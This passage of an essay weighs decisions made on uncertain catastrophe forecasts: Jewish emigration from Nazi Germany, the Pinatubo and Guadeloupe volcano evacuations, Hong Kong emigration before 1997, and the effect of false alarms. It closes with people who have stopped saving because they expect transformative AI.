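| 1934–1937 | about 24,000 a year |
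| 1938 | about 36,000 |
| 1939 | about 77,000 |

The average for 1934 to 1937 is based on economic historian Kurt Zielenziger's count of 135,000 emigrants by the end of 1937, as reported in the Leo Baeck Institute's *Counting refugees*. The other figures come from the museum, which says those for 1938 and 1939 include Austria. They probably cover only Germany, because the museum also says that 117,000 Jews left Austria alone. The table adds up to about 248,000, which is close to the 250,000 in holocaust.cz's *Jews and Jewish organisations under the swastika* but below the museum's own total of 282,000 by September 1939.

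About 163,000 Jews were still in Germany when the government banned emigration. The Nazis murdered the vast majority of them.

### The rising price of leaving

Since 1931, wealthy people leaving Germany had owed a flight tax of 25% of their property. According to Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German history-teaching site, the Nazi government lowered the threshold from 200,000 marks to 50,000 in May 1934, which extended the tax to the middle class. What remained after the tax went into a blocked account, and the central bank converted only part of it into foreign currency.

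Ritschl (2019), in *Financial Destruction*, calculated the combined effect. If the bank converts a share q, the emigrant keeps 0.75q. In 1934 the bank converted about 80%, so someone with 100,000 marks could take the equivalent of 60,000 abroad. In 1937 it converted 10%, and the same person could take 7,500. The loss rose from 40% in 1934 to 74% in 1935, 86% in 1936 and 92.5% in 1937. He assumed that officials treated Jews like anyone else with money to transfer. He thinks they did not, so the real losses were probably higher.

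A Millerite who waited until October 23, 1844 still had a farm, but a Jewish family that waited from 1934 to 1937 to see how things would go lost most of what it could have taken with it. The tax on emigrants also gave people a reason to stay, because until 1938 the government took far more from Jews who left than from those who remained. After Kristallnacht, the pogrom of November 1938, the government also imposed a levy that eventually took 25% of the property of better-off Jews still in the country. By then emigrants could save almost nothing. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Nazi restrictions, special taxes strip Jews of wealth* reported that they could normally take ten marks in cash, and could sell their blocked marks to a state bank for about 6.5% of their value if the bank was willing to buy.

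### What people could see in 1933

In the spring of 1933 the new government organized a boycott of Jewish shops and dismissed Jews from the civil service. Nazi Party men and police held people without charge in what they called protective custody, and many came home badly beaten. The danger was clear, but it was less clear how long it would last. Hitler was Germany's third new chancellor in eight months. In *The Refugee's Dilemma*, Buggle, Mayer and colleagues quote a common opinion of the time: "Such an insane dictatorship cannot last long."

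Hardly anyone foresaw genocide. The government's plans in 1933 included persecution and expulsion but no program of mass murder. Backhaus and Gross write in *The Year 1938* that many Jews who felt deeply attached to Germany, or had no prospect of getting out, hoped to go on living there in a sort of ghetto under discriminatory laws. Nazi policy before the war was to drive Jews out. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *100,000 Jews quit Reich in 3 years, Nazi body reports*, one Nazi institute counted only 15,000 departures in 1937 and complained that at this rate it would take thirty years to remove all Jews from Germany.

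More than two-thirds of the Jewish community was still in Germany at the end of 1938. Historians have disagreed about whether people stayed because they underestimated the threat or because they had nowhere to go. Buggle and colleagues tested both explanations using a list of residents, compiled by the German Federal Archives, that records who emigrated, when and to where. For each adult, they looked at people of about the same age who were born in the same town but lived in another city. Such people probably knew each other, but a violent party boss in one city would directly threaten only the person who lived there.

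People were more likely to leave if the Nazis had detained some of these distant acquaintances, or if more of them had already emigrated. An increase of one standard deviation in the number who had emigrated raised a person's chance of leaving in a given year by 1.1 percentage points, a fifth of the average. The economists estimate from simulations that emigration would have been 12% to 20% higher if foreign countries had let refugees work after the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, which stripped Jews of civil rights. They conclude that barriers abroad kept more people in Germany than underestimating the threat did.

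The study has no data on wealth or education, and its conclusion depends on a model of how people choose. But the visa queues support that conclusion for the late 1930s. By June 1939, 309,000 German, Austrian and Czech Jews had applied for American visas, more than eleven times the 27,000 available each year. At a conference in Evian, France, in July 1938, the Dominican Republic was the only one of 32 countries willing to commit to taking more refugees. Misjudgment probably mattered more in 1933, when many people expected Hitler to fall, than it did later.

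Kurt Klein's family, from the small town of Walldorf, decided to leave. Kurt reached the United States in 1937, when he was about 17, but his parents could not get out. In 1940 the Nazis deported them to a camp in France, and in August 1942 to Auschwitz.

### A modest forecast was enough

A Jewish family could have good reason to leave without foreseeing mass murder. Suppose that in 1934 it has 100,000 marks. Leaving costs it 40,000 marks in tax and exchange losses, and perhaps another 60,000 in lower earnings while it starts again abroad. If the persecution continues, staying will cost the family its business and most of its income, say 300,000 marks. Leaving makes it 200,000 marks better off if the regime lasts and 100,000 worse off if the regime soon falls. Leaving is the better choice if the chance that the regime lasts is above 100,000/300,000, or one in three, so the family could be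 right to go even if it thought Hitler would probably be gone in a year or two.

By 1937 the loss on the savings had risen to 92,500 marks, which raises the break-even probability to about 51%. But the regime had by then lasted four years, and few people could still have thought it more likely than not to disappear soon. Any chance that the Nazis would kill the family lowers both break-even probabilities.

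Leaving helped emigrants so much because they had decades of life ahead of them in a country that still functioned. The household in the earlier example could gain only a few better months, so it needed to be 94% sure before giving up its house.

### Where they went

Most of the emigrants of 1933 went to neighboring countries, which let them keep in touch with relatives and return if Hitler fell. France also looked safe in 1933, with one of the strongest armies in Europe. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Jewish emigration from Germany, 1933–1940* shows 38,000 people going to France and 30,000 each to Belgium and the Netherlands over the whole period. Germany conquered all three countries in 1940, and the museum says the Nazis later caught most of those who had fled to neighboring countries in 1933.

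Zielenziger, who counted the emigrants, had himself fled to Amsterdam with his wife and son soon after the Nazis took power. He helped found an office there to document the persecution. He died in the Bergen-Belsen concentration camp in 1944. About three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, compared with about a quarter of those in France, where foreign Jews were in the most danger.

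Zielenziger's forecast about Germany was as good as Szilard's, and he acted on it early. Szilard's first refuge, Austria, was no safer, since Germany annexed it in 1938, but he had moved on to London within months and later went to the United States. Choosing between Amsterdam and New York required a forecast about a European war, which was much harder to make in 1933 than the forecast about Germany that led people to leave. Staying close to Germany made the move easier to reverse but left people within reach of the danger they had fled.

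### Pinatubo, 1991

The events of 1933 happened only once, so we can't measure how often such a forecast would have been right. Two volcanic crises offer a closer comparison. In both, officials ordered tens of thousands of people to leave based on uncertain warnings, but a major eruption followed in only one.

Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, had been quiet for about 500 years when steam explosions opened new vents on April 2, 1991. *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, by Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues, describes how their team of Philippine and American scientists tried to work out what was happening. Philippine officials moved about 5,000 people from villages within 10 kilometers of the summit almost at once. In May the scientists measured the volcano emitting about 500 tons of sulfur dioxide a day. Emissions increased tenfold in two weeks, which suggested that magma was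 rising. Old deposits showed that Pinatubo erupted every 500 to 1,000 years, and that every eruption the scientists could identify had been big.

Even so, until early June the team could not say for certain that the volcano would erupt. An overseas colleague who had seen only some of the earthquake data advised that the tremors were not very dangerous in themselves. Many residents did not believe they lived near a volcano, and the scientists feared that a false alarm would destroy what trust people had in them.

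Volcanologists at Pinatubo in 1991 tied their warnings to five alert levels, and the evacuation zone grew as evidence of an eruption accumulated. On June 7 they announced that an eruption was possible within 24 hours, and reporters complained when a day passed without one. On June 10 the US Air Force moved 14,500 people out of Clark Air Base, and the mayor of the nearest city accused the Americans of causing panic. John Ewert, a volcanologist, recalled in Live Science's *Pinatubo Flashback, June 10, 1991*, "We've inconvenienced a lot of people and we've cost a lot of money". The main eruption came on June 15.

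The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo killed between 200 and 300 people, most of them when roofs collapsed under wet ash. Punongbayan and colleagues estimate that more than 20,000 people escaped certain death. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Benefits of Volcano Monitoring Far Outweigh Costs* (1997) estimates that at least 5,000 lives were saved, and perhaps 20,000. Both estimates come from the agencies that gave the warnings, but about 20,000 people had lived in the villages on the upper slopes, which the eruption completely destroyed. The Geological Survey estimates that the forecasts and evacuation cost about $56 million and saved at least $250 million in property.

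That cost is too low if it is meant to cover everything that happened to the evacuees. The Asian Disaster Reduction Center estimates that caring for them cost at least $93 million in 1991 and 1992 alone, although much of this went to people who no longer had homes to return to. Newhall, in *The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo and its muddy aftermath*, also counts about 500 deaths from measles in the evacuation camps, which by his figures is more than died in the eruption. The evacuation still saved many times more lives than were lost in the camps, and vaccination could have prevented many of the camp deaths.

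### Guadeloupe, 1976

La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, normally produced about 15 small earthquakes a month. The number began to rise in July 1975. On July 8, 1976, an explosion covered the area in ash and darkness, and about 25,000 people fled without waiting for orders. Nearly all of them were back two weeks later. In August, instruments recorded nearly 6,000 earthquakes.

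Scientists disagreed in public about the cause. If it was boiling groundwater, the explosions would stay fairly small, but if it was rising magma, the volcano might erupt as Mont Pelée had on nearby Martinique in 1902, killing about 28,000 people within minutes. Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories of a Paris research institute, insisted that there was no magma. On August 10 another expert, J. Tomblin, estimated a 25% chance that there was magma and, if there was, a 50% chance of a large eruption, or 12.5% overall. Two days later scientists reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, a sign that new magma was close to the surface.

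On August 15, 1976, the prefect of Guadeloupe, the French government's representative, ordered 73,600 people to leave the area around La Soufrière volcano. About 2,000 refused. The next day he said there was only one chance in 10,000 that nothing would happen. Steam explosions continued until March 1977, but there was no major eruption and nobody died. Most people who left stayed away for four to six months. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) cites an estimated cost of $342 million, about $4,600 for each person ordered out.

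The harm continued after the evacuees returned. Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues explain in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (2015) that the evacuation reinforced an existing plan to move the banana port from Basse-Terre, the island's capital, to a rival city. Basse-Terre's economy suffered badly, and many islanders still think officials exaggerated the danger for political reasons.

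### Was the Guadeloupe evacuation a mistake?

Hincks and colleagues tried to work out what conclusions the evidence available in 1976 justified. They built a network of probabilities linking observations, such as earthquakes and gas, to processes scientists could not observe, such as rising magma, using numbers that seven volcanologists supplied in 2007. For August 31, 1976, the network gives about a 40% chance of a magmatic eruption within three months and a 50% chance of no eruption. Tazieff had thought a disaster very unlikely, and none came, but he was probably wrong about the magma. The more widely accepted explanation today is that magma caused the crisis but never reached the surface. The evidence of 1976 did not justify Tazieff's confidence, and the prefect's confidence was even less justified.

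The 40% estimate has weaknesses. The volcanologists knew how the crisis had ended and admitted that they could not fully return to the thinking of 1976. Knowing that nothing had happened more likely lowered their estimates than raised them. But the figure also counts glass that was thought to be fresh and later turned out to come from an eruption around 1530.

There was a fair case for leaving even at Tomblin's lower estimate of a 12.5% chance of an eruption, which he gave before anyone had reported the glass. The Geological Survey mentions cost-benefit studies that value a life at between $100,000 and $1 million. At $300,000 a life, an evacuation costing $342 million has to save 1,140 lives on average to be worthwhile. If the chance of an eruption was 40%, the eruption would have had to kill about 2,850 people, or 4% of those ordered out. At 12.5%, it would have had to kill about 9,100,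 or 12%, a far smaller share than in the town of Saint-Pierre, where Mont Pelée had killed nearly everyone.

The August 15 evacuation order was therefore reasonable, but the case for keeping people away weakened quickly. By September 6 a new map showed that parts of the evacuated area were in much less danger than officials had thought. On September 19 an American laboratory reported no fresh glass in ash from the July explosion. The prefect reopened some towns in stages, at first only by day, but the evacuation did not formally end until December 15. The president had also made it harder to end by asking, on a visit in May, for a policy of zero risk, under which people could not go home while any chance of an eruption remained.

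Scientists at Pinatubo made a similar error on June 9, when observers wrongly reported a pyroclastic flow, an avalanche of hot ash and gas, and the team raised the alert to its highest level. Punongbayan and colleagues now consider the mistake useful because it persuaded more people to flee. In Guadeloupe, the mistaken report of fresh glass became a scandal. People judged the two errors by what the volcanoes did next, much as the participants in Aiyer's experiment judged the surgeon by whether the patient lived.

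One advantage of the Pinatubo evacuation was that most people left in the last ten days, when the signs were strongest, so fewer would have spent months away for nothing if the volcano had gone quiet. The scientists could wait that long because they had better instruments than their colleagues in 1976 and because the volcano did not erupt sooner, though they later wrote that Pinatubo "almost overtook us".

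### Hong Kong before 1997

In 1984 Britain agreed to return Hong Kong to China on July 1, 1997, which gave residents thirteen years' notice. China promised that Hong Kong could keep its own economic and legal system, but many residents doubted the promise, especially after Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989. Emigration rose from about 20,000 people a year in the early 1980s to 62,000 in 1990, according to government figures in *Population and Immigration*. Hong Kong Free Press (2017) reports that it peaked at 66,200 in 1992.

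The South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong's children of 'split families' on the move* puts the number of people who left Hong Kong from 1984 to 1997 at about 500,000, or roughly one resident in twelve. People left partly because they feared China and partly because Canada, Australia and the United States were admitting more immigrants. More than a third of those who left in 1991 were professionals, technicians, administrators or managers.

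Many emigrants wanted the right to live abroad more than they wanted to live there. A year before the handover, Irvine wrote in *Foreign passport, who needs one?* that Hong Kong people with enough money would by then have bought "insurance policies called foreign passports". Getting one usually meant living in another country for a few years. Some governments made it much easier. Britain offered full citizenship to 50,000 heads of household and their families without requiring them to move, because it hoped that people with a way out would feel safe enough to stay. Singapore gave thousands of skilled workers permission to settle that they could use years later.

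Families who left often lived apart. The South China Morning Post describes a girl who was 11 when she moved to Sydney in 1988 with her mother, two brothers and sister, while her father went on working in Hong Kong. Such fathers were common enough to have a nickname, "astronauts", because they spent so much time in the air. Families seem to have expected to earn much less abroad, since they accepted this arrangement. Some people who moved outright were happy with the move. One emigrant told Hong Kong Free Press that he loved the space in Australia, where he had a four-bedroom house and a vegetable patch.

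People began returning well before the handover. In a survey reported in *Emigration from Hong Kong 1991* (1991), 19% of people with the right to live abroad had someone in their household who had emigrated and come back to work. The South China Morning Post's *Tens of thousands of Hongkongers return from Canada since 1996* cites an estimate of about 296,000 Canadians in the city, based on a telephone poll. Some of them had never lived in Hong Kong, but so large a number suggests that going back was common.

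For two decades those who had stayed seemed to have judged better. By 2003 only 9,600 people a year were emigrating, according to the Hong Kong Government's *Hong Kong 2003*. Census figures in LSE's *Hong Kong the rise and fall of a successful political compromise* (2023) show that more people moved to Hong Kong than left even in the years before the handover.

On June 30, 2020, after a year of mass protests, China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong. The law set sentences of up to life in prison for secession, subversion and collusion with foreign forces, and the authorities used it to arrest opposition politicians and newspaper editors. In *Hong Kong Exodus (Part 2)*, Kern counts 219,919 people who have since received a special British visa, and says many knew they might earn much less in Britain.

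Emigrants who expected a crackdown in 1997 were 23 years early. But few had a firm date in mind, and a 3% chance of a crackdown each year from 1997 would have added up to about an even chance by 2020. Someone who held that view in 1990 had good reason to get a foreign passport and much less reason to give up a career in Hong Kong at once. Families who got a passport and returned to Hong Kong had most of the good years there and could still leave in 2020. The South China Morning Post reports that members of split families are among those now going abroad again.

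The new law does not show that everyone who left in 1990 chose well. A surgeon who became a shopkeeper in Toronto at 40 would have been 70 when it came into force, and would have given up a surgical career to avoid it. The move may have been worth more to the surgeon's children, who would have been mid-career in 2020 and already had somewhere else to live.

Many Hong Kong residents who had not secured the right to live abroad before the 1997 handover later got another chance to leave. They had registered as British Nationals (Overseas), a status that gave them a travel document but no right to live in Britain. In 2021 Britain began offering people with that status a visa that can lead to citizenship. Nobody could have counted on this in 1997, and the Jews who applied for American visas in 1939 received no similar offer.

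## Which features separated justified from costly decisions

Waiting worked out for many people in Hong Kong but was fatal for most Jews still in Germany in 1941, so no rule as simple as "wait" or "act early" fits every case.

The table compares twelve decisions by narrower features. The evidence available at the time justified only the first six, because it put the chance of the event above the break-even probability in those cases.

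| Decision | Ground of the forecast | Fixed date | Signs an outsider could check | Committed | Reversible | Who gained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Germany, 1933–34 | Boycott, dismissals, arrests | No | Yes | Much of a family's savings, often a career | Partly | German treasury | Escape, though the Nazis later caught many in nearby countries |
| Evacuating Guadeloupe, 1976 | Earthquakes, explosions, ash | No | Yes | Four to six months away from home | Yes, at high cost | A rival port city | No major eruption |
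| Spending savings with AIDS, before 1996 | Diagnosis and death rates | No | Yes | Often all savings | No | The patients | Most probably died as expected; some survivors were poor |
| Getting a foreign passport in Hong Kong, before 1997 | Handover to China, killings of 1989 | 1997 | Yes | Often a few years abroad | Yes | Receiving countries | Crackdown in 2020 |
| Evacuating Pinatubo, 1991 | Gas, earthquakes, old deposits | No | Yes | Days or weeks away, if the home survived | Yes | Nobody | Eruption; thousands of lives saved |
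| Storing food for Y2K, 1999 | Known software fault | January 1, 2000 | Yes | A small sum | Yes, by eating it | Shops | Few failures |
| Leaving crops in the field, 1844 | Bible calculation | October 22 | None before the date | Up to a year's main crop | No | Nobody | Nothing happened; some families needed help |
| Xhosa cattle-killing, 1856–57 | Prophecy, alongside real cattle disease | Several | For the disease only | Nearly all food and savings | No | Colonial government | About 40,000 starved |
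| Killing pets, 1939 | War and official bombing forecasts | No | Yes | The pet's life | No | Nobody | Bombing came a year later; most pets would have lived |
| Giving up training or children, 1966–75 | Bible chronology | Autumn 1975 | None | Careers, years of fertility | Less so with age | Jehovah's Witnesses, who got more preachers | Nothing happened; nobody counted the losses |
| Moving to shelters in Montana, 1990 | A leader's messages | March–April | Yes, but she dismissed them | Homes, jobs, borrowed money | With difficulty | Nobody clearly | No war; debts |
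| Robert Fitzpatrick's posters, 2011 | Bible calculation | May 21 | None | About $140,000 of savings | No | Advertising companies | Nothing happened |

### Features of the forecast

All six justified decisions rested on an account of how the event would come about, such as magma rising or a hostile government using its police. Five of the six unjustified decisions rested mainly on a prophet's word or a reading of scripture. The exception was the killing of the pets, which responded to a real threat from German bombers.

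A forecast can be wrong even when it comes with a plausible mechanism. Paul Ehrlich could explain how population would grow faster than the food supply, and believers in peak oil could explain why wells run dry. Neither accounted for how farmers and drilling companies would respond.

A decision can be justified even if the person making it doesn't understand the mechanism behind the prediction. Villagers on Pinatubo who did not know they lived near a volcano had to trust the scientists, just as church members in Montana trusted Elizabeth Clare Prophet. But other scientists with the right instrument could measure the volcano's gas, while nobody could check a message from an Ascended Master.

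Evidence supports a forecast only if it could have come out the other way. In Guadeloupe, some evidence went against the forecast when an American laboratory found no fresh glass in the ash. The Millerites had no comparable evidence to check before October 22. The Xhosa and the church in Montana did get contrary evidence, but their leaders explained it away. King Sarhili blamed the failure of the first date on people who had sold their cattle, and Prophet called the fall of the Berlin Wall a trick. According to Luu, Ehrlich changed the dates of his predicted famines, then denied that he and his wife had ever made predictions. It therefore helps to ask forecasters beforehand which result would change their minds.

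The source of a fixed date matters more than its presence, although five of the unjustified decisions had one and only two of the justified ones did. The Y2K date came from the software fault and the Hong Kong date from a treaty, whereas Miller and Camping calculated theirs from Bible verses. A fixed date also helps believers find out sooner if they are wrong.

Advice can be wrong even when the adviser does not profit from it. William Miller lost money by preaching. In Britain, an official committee told owners it was kindest to destroy pets they could not place, though it had nothing to gain from the animals' deaths. Atlas Obscura, a travel and history site, reports that the committee soon told people who were staying at home not to have their animals destroyed, but too late to stop the killing. In Guadeloupe, Haroun Tazieff announced in mid-July 1976 that the population faced no risk at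 all and then left the island, according to a conference talk by Beauducel (2008). The evidence did not support his claim, though he had no obvious way to profit from it.

People can be right to act on a warning even when others profit from it. Y2K consultants earned a great deal by repairing a real fault, and emigrants from Germany were right to leave even though the treasury took a large share of what they owned. Asking who profits is a good way to catch a fraud like Lee Jang-rim, but not an honest mistake.

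### What forecasters' records add

These comparisons are partly circular, because anyone who judges whether a forecast was justified has already looked at its mechanism and evidence. Studies that score forecasts by their results avoid this problem.

Among the futurists Luu graded, the business writer Patrick Dixon scored highest, at 10%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%. The futurists tended to explain everything with one or two big ideas, to know their subjects only superficially, and to ignore their past mistakes. On a quick look, famous pessimists seemed no more accurate than optimists.

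Luu also examined a few people with better records, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his predictions right. They knew their subjects in depth and were critical of their own errors. But Luu chose them from memory, and Yegge was mostly predicting five to ten years ahead in his own field, which is easier than predicting all of society in 2050.

The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against other people's bold claims. Luu points out that someone using this method never predicts a big change until it is already very likely. The method would have helped a Millerite but hurt a Jewish family in 1934, which had reason to leave even if it thought the regime had only a one-in-three chance of lasting.

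The psychologist Philip Tetlock has tested political experts more systematically. In his early work, they barely did better than someone who gives each of three outcomes an equal chance, according to *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's notes on Tetlock's book. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports more mixed results for forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

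Some of the forecasts were about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. When specialists in the subject rated this more likely than not, they were wrong 23% of the time (15 of 66 forecasts), compared with 45% (37 of 83) for other well-educated forecasters. The corresponding figures for whether national borders would change were 24% and 27%, and overall the specialists were no more accurate than the others. They may have done better on the nuclear forecasts because a bomb program takes years and leaves traces, while a border can change after a sudden war.

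The study had only four proliferation specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and the researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Even so, it suggests that knowing how something happens can help people predict it decades ahead. It also suggests that such forecasts might have a three-in-four chance of being right. That is enough for a decision that breaks even at one in three, but not for giving up a house, which needed 94%.

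Forecasters' records are least helpful for rare disasters, because until a disaster happens, those who gave it the lowest odds score best, whether or not the risk was real. In 1997, proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. When Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if a war had broken out, the specialists did worse.

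### Features of the response

A decision can be bad even if the person can bear the loss. Pet owners could bear their losses, as could a Millerite who closed his shop for ten days. Jewish emigrants from Germany and people with AIDS often gave up most of what they had, and they were right to. For the emigrants, staying would have been much worse, and patients who were dying would soon have no use for money.

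Keeping the possible loss bearable limits the damage from a mistake. The Millerites and the Xhosa had similarly poor grounds for expecting the dead to rise, but hardly any Millerites went hungry for long, while tens of thousands of Xhosa starved.

A small loss also makes it less important to get the probability right. For a household that would eat most of its stored food anyway, the break-even probability was about 0.25%. If it believes the risk is 5% and the true figure is 0.5%, it has overestimated the danger tenfold and should still buy the food. But the household deciding whether to give up its house makes the wrong choice if it believes the chance is 95% and the true figure is 90%. Few people can tell 90% from 95%, so decisions that depend on the difference are rarely safe.

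Decisions that help under several possible outcomes depend least on an accurate forecast. A Hong Kong family could use its foreign passport to study or work abroad even if China kept its promises. But such options are not always available. Leaving the slopes of a volcano helps only if it erupts, and leaving was still the right decision at Pinatubo.

Plans that keep several options open can also trap people, because such plans are only as good as their result in the worst future they are meant to cover. Most of the emigrants who stayed close to Germany in case Hitler fell were trapped this way.

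Freedom to leave the group mattered most where believers thought doubters were holding back the event. Sarhili's men seized cattle from owners who refused to slaughter them, so even a Xhosa family that rightly doubted the prophecy could lose its herd. Leaving can be hard even without force. Charles Laughead, who had lost his job over his belief in flying saucers, said he could not afford to doubt.

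Coercion does not reliably separate the costly decisions from the justified ones. Camping's listeners could turn off the radio, and nobody made Fitzpatrick spend his savings. Being free to walk away protects people who have doubts, but it did not help Fitzpatrick because he had none. In the evacuations, officials ordered people out and were right to do so.

### Good forecasts with bad responses, and the reverse

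A causal mechanism and checkable signs are features of a forecast, while a bearable loss, usefulness in several futures and freedom to leave are features of a response. The two need to be judged separately, because three of the cases show that good forecasts don't always lead to good responses.

British pet owners in September 1939 were right to expect bombers, although the poison gas that many also feared never came. Killing their pets was still a poor response for most of them. They could not yet know how well pets would be fed during the war, but they could have waited to find out. In a 2025 extract from her book, Kean notes that the Battersea Dogs' Home urged people to take their animals home again, and that civil servants later made sure dogs could be fed. Less than halfway through the war, more than three and a half million animals were wearing official identity discs.

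People with AIDS had nearly the same prognosis but responded very differently. Wink Intel's *The Gay Men Who Have Lived for Years With Someone Waiting* (2018) describes Scott, who had no children and was paying about $1,000 a month for life insurance. He sold his $600,000 policy for $167,000, a smaller share of its value than earlier sellers had received, because new drugs had made buyers warier. He later used the money to start a publishing company. Other sellers bought homes in Palm Springs, California. A home there let them spend what might be their last years somewhere they liked, and they would still own it if they survived.

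Borrowing was costly for one person who expected to die soon. *Debtor's Prison*, published in POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, recounts how its writer got a cancer diagnosis and lost a publishing job in the same week of 1984, at age 26. The writer responded by running up credit card debt and partying. The cancer went into remission, and repairing the damage took more than ten years. A better forecast would have helped, and so would spending only money the writer already had.

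The decision to evacuate in Guadeloupe was sound, even though the feared major eruption never came. Komorowski and colleagues conclude that a formal analysis at the time would have supported it. The officials' mistake was to keep people away for months after the evidence had weakened. If we judge the evacuation only by whether the major eruption came, we condemn all of it and miss what officials could have done better.

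### False alarms

A false alarm may also do harm if people ignore the next warning. Some false alarms are unavoidable. If a precaution is worth taking at a 10% chance of disaster, about nine in ten warnings issued at that level will be false. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that 74% of US tornado warnings over five years were false. Sheltering in a cellar for half an hour is still sensible when about one warning in four is real.

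Researchers disagree about how much false alarms change what people do. Trainor and colleagues interviewed people within a month of severe storms and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. They urged caution about the result, partly because few of the people they approached responded. In an earlier study, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter compared casualties across the United States. According to Trainor, they linked a high rate of false alarms to 29% to 40% more casualties.

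Yet Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such link between a county's false alarms and what residents of the southeastern United States did, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. By contrast, *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 people in southern Japan, found that people who thought flood warnings were often wrong were less likely to evacuate, though this link was weaker among those who felt relieved or pleased when a flood did not come.

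In all three surveys, people's impressions of how often warnings fail had little to do with how often they actually fail. In Trainor's sample, more than 60% thought their area had few false alarms or none.

An experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which participants decided whether to salt roads against ice, with advice from a computer. When false alarms rose from 64% to 68% of the computer's recommendations to salt, participants trusted the advice less and followed it less often. The effect was moderate, and the participants were not in danger.

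False alarms probably reduce compliance somewhat, and explaining a warning seems to help. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026), in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, conclude that people generally keep responding to warnings if they understand the basis for them. They wrote this after hundreds of people in Wellington, New Zealand, left their homes because of forecast waves that did little damage. The waves did arrive, and one buoy recorded a height of about 10 meters, but flooding also depends on the tide and the shape of the coast. Knowing this could help residents see why the forecast was reasonable, but if they had only been told to leave, they might think the forecasters had invented the danger.

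The lesson of a false alarm depends on why it was false. In 1996 the Los Angeles Times' *Volcanoes* suggested that Guadeloupe's experience might be repeated on the nearby island of Montserrat, where a volcano had become active. On June 25, 1997, an avalanche of hot rock and gas from that volcano devastated nine villages. At least ten people died and nine more were missing, presumed dead, according to Svitil in *The Year in Science*. The quiet end in Guadeloupe was a reason to look harder for fresh glass in volcanic ash, but it was almost no evidence about the magma under Montserrat. A missed date should count more heavily against a preacher who uses the same method to calculate the next one.

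### Objections to the comparison

The table's most obvious weakness is that most of its cases are famous, and people remember disasters and narrow escapes better than dull outcomes. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes the same problem in arguments about forecasting, where each side lists the hits or misses that suit it. The table is also split evenly between justified and unjustified decisions by design, so it doesn't show how often such forecasts come true.

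Selection bias weakens the counterexamples less, because a single case, such as the pets, is enough to show that a sound forecast does not guarantee a sound decision, however the case became known. The points about small losses and reversibility depend mostly on the break-even formula, which applies equally to people nobody has heard of. Selection bias most weakens the claim that justified decisions rest on a mechanism and checkable signs. Tetlock's results on nuclear weapons give that claim some independent support, while his results on borders show its limits.

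Hindsight is harder to remove. Many intelligent people in 1933 thought the regime would collapse, and that year's arrests look like a clear sign now partly because we know what followed. Hindsight is less of a problem for the date, the amount committed and the chance of undoing the act, because anyone could have filled in those columns before the outcome was known. Judging the signs takes more interpretation. A table drawn up in August 1976 would have included volcanic glass that was thought to be fresh but later turned out to be centuries old. The ratings do not simply follow the outcomes, however. The Guadeloupe evacuation is rated justified although the major eruption never came, and the killing of the pets is rated unjustified although the bombers did come.

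People who prepared quietly and lost little rarely appear in the records, so preparing probably looks more foolish than it usually was. Newspapers had no reason to report on someone who stored food in 2008 and later ate it. The survey of peak oil believers includes some of these people, since far more had stockpiled goods than had changed occupation. Including them in the table would add many more cheap, reversible acts that did no harm.

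Cases that nobody counted could make large commitments look better or worse than they do in the record. Some families moved to the country, liked it and never mentioned the forecast again. Other people went bankrupt over a shelter in Montana, or left the Jehovah's Witnesses at 45 without the children they had wanted.

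## How people are changing their lives because of AI

Nobody has counted the people who are changing their lives because of AI. The evidence comes from interviews, blogs and forum threads, mostly about people who work on AI or campaign against it.

### People who have stopped saving

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended. In October 2026 he said on a podcast that he does not save for retirement. He had not added money in a decade to the 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, that he still has from his time as an engineer at Google. He also said he thought it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left (Gioino 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*).

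An even chance of extinction within ten years means an annual hazard of about 7%, which is high enough to justify saving much less under the saving rule. But Soares gave that estimate in 2026, about ten years after he stopped contributing around 2016. Whether he was right to stop depends on the odds he had reason to believe at the time. If he would otherwise have contributed $6,000 a year, he now has about $75,000 less, assuming a 5% return.

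Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has said that he has less money each year than the year before. He appears in a Business Insider feature by Rob Price, which the Chinese blog 不懂经 republished in translation (*他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*, 2026). Another person in the feature found it hard to imagine leaving money in an account until age 60, when the world would be so different. The blogger adds a story, without naming anyone, that young AI researchers in Silicon Valley are taking up smoking because they expect AI to cure cancer within a few years.

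Journalists look for people who have done something striking, so these people are probably unusual even among those who expect transformative AI soon, though the evidence is thin. On November 18, 2026, a user of LessWrong, a forum where many people expect this, asked, "Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?" (Annapurna, 2026). The first two people to answer had not stopped, and one was being more careful with money than before.

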